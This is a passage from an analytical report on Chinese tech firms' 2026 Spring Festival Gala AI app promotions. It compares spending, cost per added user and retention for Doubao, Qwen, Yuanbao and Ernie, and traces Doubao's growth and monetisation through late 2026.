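Morgan Stanley's four figures add up to its total if the estimates for Alibaba and ByteDance are treated as minimums. Diandian reported DataEye's total as more than 10 billion yuan, but the three amounts add up to 8.5 to 9 billion.

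Morgan Stanley valued the 100,000 products ByteDance gave away at about 1.5 billion yuan and thought total spending was far higher. DataEye estimated that the whole holiday marketing campaign cost 1.5 to 2 billion yuan. DataEye's lower total is easier to believe, because Morgan Stanley's valuation implies an implausibly high average of 15,000 yuan per prize.

Neither estimate gives a separate amount for the Gala partnership. Deep News' *AI Battle Heats Up During Horse Year Spring Festival* reported that Alibaba sponsored four provincial galas at a tenth of the cost of the national one, but Alibaba's price isn't public, so the national figure can't be calculated from it.

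Morgan Stanley reached its figure for Alibaba by multiplying about 200 million orders by 25 yuan, which gives 5 billion yuan before any brand advertising. This assumes that every order used a full voucher. If only three in five did, the vouchers would have cost 3 billion yuan, the amount Alibaba originally pledged. But Alibaba extended the vouchers until 3 March and, according to Diandian, increased its investment to more than 6 billion yuan, so the higher estimates are plausible.

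Some English-language reports give much larger sums because of translation errors. Deep News reported in its article on the provincial galas that Alibaba spent 30 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion and Baidu 5 billion, each ten times the company's announced budget. Deep News' *AI Red Packet Battle Concludes with 80 Billion Yuan Investment* also put the total at ten times Morgan Stanley's figure.

The mistake probably comes from the Chinese unit *yi*, which means 100 million. Alibaba's 3 billion yuan is 30 *yi*, which becomes 30 billion if someone translates *yi* as "billion". Deep News made the same error with Baidu's 2019 red packets, reporting 9 billion yuan instead of 900 million. Its figure of over 10 billion yuan for ByteDance in 2026 should therefore probably be over 1 billion, which is close to the other estimates.

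### The cost of an added user

Doubao spent about 25 yuan for each of the 60.5 million daily users it added between 10 and 16 February, based on Morgan Stanley's spending figure of 1.5 billion yuan. The table compares this with Qwen and Yuanbao, assuming they spent 5 billion and 1 billion yuan respectively. It also shows the cost per added user if growth is measured by February's average daily use or by each app's best week.

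| Spending per added user | Doubao | Qwen | Yuanbao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users, baseline to peak | 25 yuan | 88 yuan | 30 yuan |
| Average daily users, January to February | 70 yuan | 153 yuan | 98 yuan |
| Weekly users, earlier level to best week | 20 yuan | 34 yuan | 28 yuan |

The weekly comparison starts from each app's average in early 2026, except for Yuanbao, where it starts from the level at the end of 2025. Comparing by week lowers Qwen's cost figure the most, because Alibaba's offer drew different people on different days.

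Doubao is cheapest on all three measures, but its advantage over Yuanbao is small. Doubao's peak cost per user would exceed Yuanbao's if the Gala partnership, the cash and any advertising cost ByteDance more than about 300 million yuan on top of Morgan Stanley's estimate for the prizes. Using Tencent's own count of 50 million daily users would also reduce Yuanbao's cost to about 23 yuan.

Doubao's advantage over Qwen is much more certain, because ByteDance would have had to spend nearly 3.9 billion yuan more to reach 88 yuan per user. But Alibaba was paying for sales as well as users. About 130 million people had made their first AI-assisted purchase through Qwen by 17 February, and many of the vouchers went toward orders that helped Alibaba's delivery business. Part of ByteDance's spending also promoted Volcano Engine and its business customers.

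The cost per added user is very misleading for Baidu, because it ran much of its campaign outside the separate Ernie app. Ernie's best day was only about 200,000 users above its earlier average, so Baidu's 500 million yuan would come to roughly 2,500 yuan per added user.

None of these figures includes the cost of answering users' questions. Deep News reported that serving 100 million daily users could cost hundreds of millions a month, apparently in yuan, though the estimate may be unreliable because the article gets other large numbers wrong. If the cost were 300 million yuan, each daily user would cost 3 yuan a month, and after nine months ByteDance would have spent more on serving that person than the 25 yuan it spent to attract them. A chatbot without a clear way to make money can therefore lose more on users who stay than on users who leave.

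A low cost per user at the peak can also be misleading if most of the new users soon leave. Baidu spent about 14 yuan in red packets for each extra daily user on the night of the 2019 Gala. By March, so many had left that the same spending came to 146 yuan per remaining user.

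## What lasted: Doubao's users from late February to December 2026

Doubao lost many of its holiday users within days, but it kept a much larger share of them than Baidu had in 2019. Its daily users probably averaged about 116 million in March, well below the New Year's Eve peak but well above January's 74.5 million. By September it had more than 200 million, though the campaign probably explains only a small part of that growth.

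### The fall after the peak

All three leading apps lost daily users after New Year's Eve, according to the AICPB counts that Pan and Goh reported. Yuanbao fell the most as Tencent's campaign wound down. Qwen fell the least and still had 22 million daily users on 21 February, which means it kept at least 60 percent of its gain since early February. AICPB attributed its smaller drop to its focus on practical, everyday tasks.

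Morgan Stanley also ranked Qwen first for retention, followed by Doubao and Yuanbao. But Alibaba's vouchers ran until 3 March, so the early counts couldn't show what Qwen's users would do once the vouchers ended. Morgan Stanley raised the same concern, according to Wallstreetcn. Li Hao, the delivery driver who tried Qwen for the free tea, told Michigan Public that he didn't use the app again after getting his drink.

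ByteDance's prize draws ended with the Gala, so they did not support Doubao's user numbers afterwards. Morgan Stanley found that Doubao's daily users dropped noticeably from the peak but settled above their earlier level. Yuanbao lost almost all the users it had gained, even though Tencent's red packets ran until 23 February.

### Doubao's daily users in late February and March

Accounts of Morgan Stanley's review don't give the level at which Doubao's daily users settled, but Shi and Guo's February average of 95.8 million allows a rough estimate. If Doubao averaged 80 to 90 million daily users in the first 15 days, which fits QuestMobile's counts for 7 and 10 February, then it averaged between 99 and 111 million in the last 12 days, after allowing for the peak on the 16th. The level at the end of the month could have been lower, because this average includes the days just after the Gala.

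QuestMobile's ambiguous remark about 40 million daily users almost certainly refers to Qwen, which averaged 38 million in February. Doubao's figures in QuestMobile's data were always much higher.

The best evidence for March is 每日新闻摘录's *豆包一季度月活达3.45亿，用户规模与使用深度双居国内AI应用首位* (2026), a repost of an article with data up to 21 April. It reports that Doubao had 345 million monthly users at the end of the first quarter and a "monthly activity rate" of 33.5 percent. If that rate is the share of monthly users who open the app on an average day, Doubao had about 116 million daily users.

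The same article claims that Doubao's daily users held steady at around 140 million after the holiday. That would mean it lost almost no users, which contradicts both AICPB and Morgan Stanley and is hard to reconcile with the February average. The article may be loosely repeating the Gala peak, or Doubao may have climbed back to that level by April.

The article puts two unnamed rivals, whose sizes fit Qwen and Yuanbao, at about 30 million and 9 million daily users. The table uses those figures and the 116 million estimate for Doubao to show how much of its increase from January to the February peak each app kept.

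| App | Average daily users in January | Daily users after the holiday | Share of the increase kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 74.5 million | about 116 million | 59% |
| Qwen | 5.7 million | about 30 million | 36% |
| Yuanbao | 7 million | about 9 million | 6% |

On these figures, Doubao overtook Qwen in retention after the vouchers ended. Qwen still grew more relative to its size, with about five times as many daily users as in January. Tencent spent a billion yuan for very little lasting gain.

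The table overstates the promotion's lasting effect, because Doubao was already growing before the Gala. Between mid-January and early February it added roughly 0.3 million daily users a day, and at that pace it would have reached about 92 million by mid-March without the promotion. It actually had about 24 million more than that, equal to about 40 percent of the extra users on New Year's Eve. The same adjustment gives 4 percent for Baidu in 2019.

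ByteDance spent about 63 yuan for each of those 24 million daily users, based on Morgan Stanley's minimum estimate of 1.5 billion yuan. Baidu had spent about 380 yuan per user on red packets alone. Doubao's result is clearly better even if the March estimate is off by several million users, though some of the 24 million may have come because of Seedance 2.0 rather than the Gala.

Chinascope's estimate, based on unspecified industry data, is much bleaker. It puts 30-day retention at 12 to 13 percent and says more than 80 percent of users stopped using the apps once the incentives ended. It also puts the companies' spending at tens of billions of yuan, several times Morgan Stanley's total.

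Even so, Doubao's numbers could fit with a low retention rate across the apps. Yuanbao's losses would lower any average. Many of Doubao's extra users on New Year's Eve already had the app and opened it once or twice a week. If the holiday got some of them to use it more often, daily users would rise even if most newcomers left.

### Users from March to September

*China's AI app market* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Doubao had about twice as many monthly users in March as the second-largest app. That app was almost certainly Qwen, which had grown faster than any other since January. By May, Doubao had 382 million monthly users, Qwen had 167 million and DeepSeek had 130 million, according to QuestMobile figures reported by TechNode. Yuanbao was not in the top three, so it presumably had fewer than 130 million.

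Doubao added another 13.78 million users in June. In September, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026) reported that the app had passed 200 million daily users.

| 2026 | Measure | Doubao | Qwen | Yuanbao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Monthly users | 345 million | about 170 million | not given |
| May | Monthly users | 382 million | 167 million | under 130 million |
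| June | Monthly users | about 396 million | not given | not given |
| September | Daily users | over 200 million | not given | not given |
| September | Uses a month per user | 72.0 | under 20 | 38.7 |

The figure of 200 million daily users is high compared with QuestMobile's monthly counts. If a third of Doubao's monthly users opened it on an average day in June, as in the first quarter, it had about 133 million daily users. But people were using the app more often. The average user launched Doubao 54.8 times a month in the first quarter and used it 72.0 times in September, according to *AI入口大战，QuestMobile：豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次、时长第一* (李, 2026). If the two counts measure the same thing, and the number of days a month on which the average user opened the app rose in proportion, June's monthly users would yield about 174 million daily users. Further growth over the summer could explain the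 remaining gap, or ByteDance may have counted more kinds of use than QuestMobile does.

Doubao's lead over Qwen in users was about the same in May as in February, with 2.5 times as many daily users on average in February and 2.3 times as many monthly users in May. But monthly counts tend to favor apps that people open only occasionally, and by September Qwen was plainly one of them. If the gap in monthly users had not changed since May, people would have used Doubao at least eight times as often as Qwen in total.

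Infrequent use matters less for a shopping assistant, because Alibaba can earn money from each order. But the pattern suggests that Qwen had not become the first app people open, which is what every company had wanted its own app to be.

Between June and September, Doubao's uses per person fell by 6.1 percent and time per person fell by 7.8 percent, to 132.5 minutes a month. DeepSeek's uses per person rose by 5.8 percent and time per person by 9.5 percent, so its users now spent slightly longer with it than Doubao's did. Doubao's declines may be a side effect of growth, since an influx of casual users would lower its averages even if existing users' habits didn't change. QuestMobile concluded that the contest to become people's entry point to AI was nearly over, and that companies were now competing over how often people used their apps.

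### How much of the growth came from the campaign

The whole market was growing quickly. AI apps had 499 million monthly users in May, 85.4 percent more than a year earlier. China Innovation Watch (2026) reported that users of AI-generated content rose by 61.7 percent in the year to March, while internet users overall rose by only 1.4 percent. Many of the newcomers were the older and small-city users all the holiday campaigns had targeted, and some of them would have tried a chatbot without the promotions.

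Doubao grew faster than the market. Its monthly users rose 143 percent in nine months, from 157 million in August 2025 to 382 million in May 2026. By then, about three in four users of AI apps used Doubao.

The timing of Doubao's growth gives a rough idea of how much the campaign contributed. Doubao gained 101 million of the 130 million users that AI apps added in the first quarter, according to 每日新闻摘录. If this is a net gain, Doubao had about 244 million monthly users in December 2025. It would then have added about 22 million a month from August to December, 34 million a month in the first quarter, and 18.5 million a month in April and May.

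Doubao would have gained about 65 million monthly users in the first quarter at its autumn pace, or about 56 million at its spring pace. It gained roughly 36 to 45 million more than that, and these extra users equal about a tenth of its total in May.

The Gala accounts for only part of that tenth, because the cash draws, Seedance 2.0, Doubao 2.0 and the holiday itself also contributed. The calculation would understate the campaign's effect if people who discovered Doubao in February recommended it to friends in April, and overstate it if the campaign mostly reached people who would have installed the app in the spring anyway.

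The campaign is an even weaker explanation for the rise in daily users from about 116 million in March to more than 200 million by September. Qwen's monthly users hardly changed between March and May, although Alibaba had spent far more than ByteDance. If holiday spending alone could produce months of growth, Qwen should have grown too. Doubao's product, its connection to Douyin and its growing familiarity are better explanations, and Doubao had all three before the Gala.

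### Earning money from Doubao

Each new user added to ByteDance's computing bill, so growth did not necessarily help its finances. ByteDance is not listed and doesn't publish comparable accounts, but Tencent's results give some idea of the cost. Five new AI products, including Yuanbao, reduced Tencent's adjusted operating profit by 8.8 billion yuan in the first quarter, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* (2026). That is nearly nine times Tencent's budget for Yuanbao's red packets.

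Yicai Global also judged that retention after the holiday was far below expectations and that the apps quickly fell down the download charts. That is a fair account of Yuanbao, but it doesn't fit Doubao well, since Doubao was first in Apple's Chinese app store about a week after the Gala.

By the spring, computing costs were pushing Doubao toward paid subscriptions, according to Sinolytics' *Weekly Facts & Figures*. In July ByteDance moved the product team of Lark, its workplace app (Feishu in China), into the group that runs Doubao, and Lark's sales and support staff into Volcano Engine. In September it was cutting about half of a Doubao team of about 50 people who worked on chat strategy and evaluation. Some of them were to move to Feishu or to the team responsible for making money from Doubao.

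By July, ByteDance was earning about $4 billion a year from AI, the most any Chinese company had publicly claimed, according to *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* (Stanciuc, 2026). *ByteDance merges Lark with Doubao after AI revenue hits US$4B run rate* (Li, 2026) specifies that this was an annualized rate for the company's large-model business. Neither article gives a separate figure for the Doubao app. Much of the money could have come from Volcano Engine's business customers rather than from people attracted by the Gala's prize draw.

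On 25 August ByteDance launched Doubao Work, an office product that can break a task into steps and operate other software. *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元* (吕, 2026) reports that it had 8 million daily users by 18 November and that its business customers brought in more than 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of continuing subscriptions. That is more than the minimum estimate of the holiday campaign's cost, but ByteDance has to pay for computing and staff out of that revenue.

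The Gala also seems to have contributed little to Doubao Work's sales. 吕 wrote the next day that these sales depended on Feishu's customers, who were already worth more than 3 billion yuan a year in 2025. An industry insider told 吕 that Doubao had entered offices through software that companies already used. The Gala may have made the name more familiar to employees, but they don't usually choose their company's software.

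Tencent's experience also suggests that success in February mattered little for office AI. Its WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users in early November, even though Yuanbao had lost nearly all its holiday gains. Tencent put WorkBuddy's annualized revenue at over $500 million, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026). Caixin nevertheless considered Doubao Work the stronger business in *腾讯WorkBuddy和豆包办公日活破千万和800万 办公智能体竞争加剧* (2026). The companies' revenue figures are not directly comparable, because Tencent annualized a single week's sales and ByteDance counted only business customers.

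ByteDance launched its Xiaodou app in November. *AI春晚启动叠加小豆APP上线 传媒板块迎双催化* (中财网, 2026) describes it as a personal assistant that brings together information from different apps, and cites analysts who expected companies with long records of their users' habits to be among the first to make money from such assistants. A family that started using Doubao at New Year and kept using it would have given ByteDance nine months of such records by the launch. Xiaodou is too new to show whether they are valuable.

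### Plans for the 2027 Gala

No AI partner or app promotion for the 2027 Gala appears to have been made public by early December 2026. China Media Group had announced only that Yu Lei would direct the show for a fifth straight year, according to IT之家's *2027 羊年央视春晚总导演公布，于蕾连续第五年扛起重任* (2026).

The lack of a partner announcement for the 2027 Gala doesn't mean much yet. China Media Group named Volcano Engine as its partner 50 days before the 2026 show. The 2027 show is on 5 February, so the same interval would put an announcement around 17 December 2026.

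中财网 also reported a call for entries to a 2027 "AI Spring Festival gala" in more than ten categories, including AI-made comic dramas, sketches and opera. The report names no organizer or commercial partner, and the event may be unrelated to the CCTV show.
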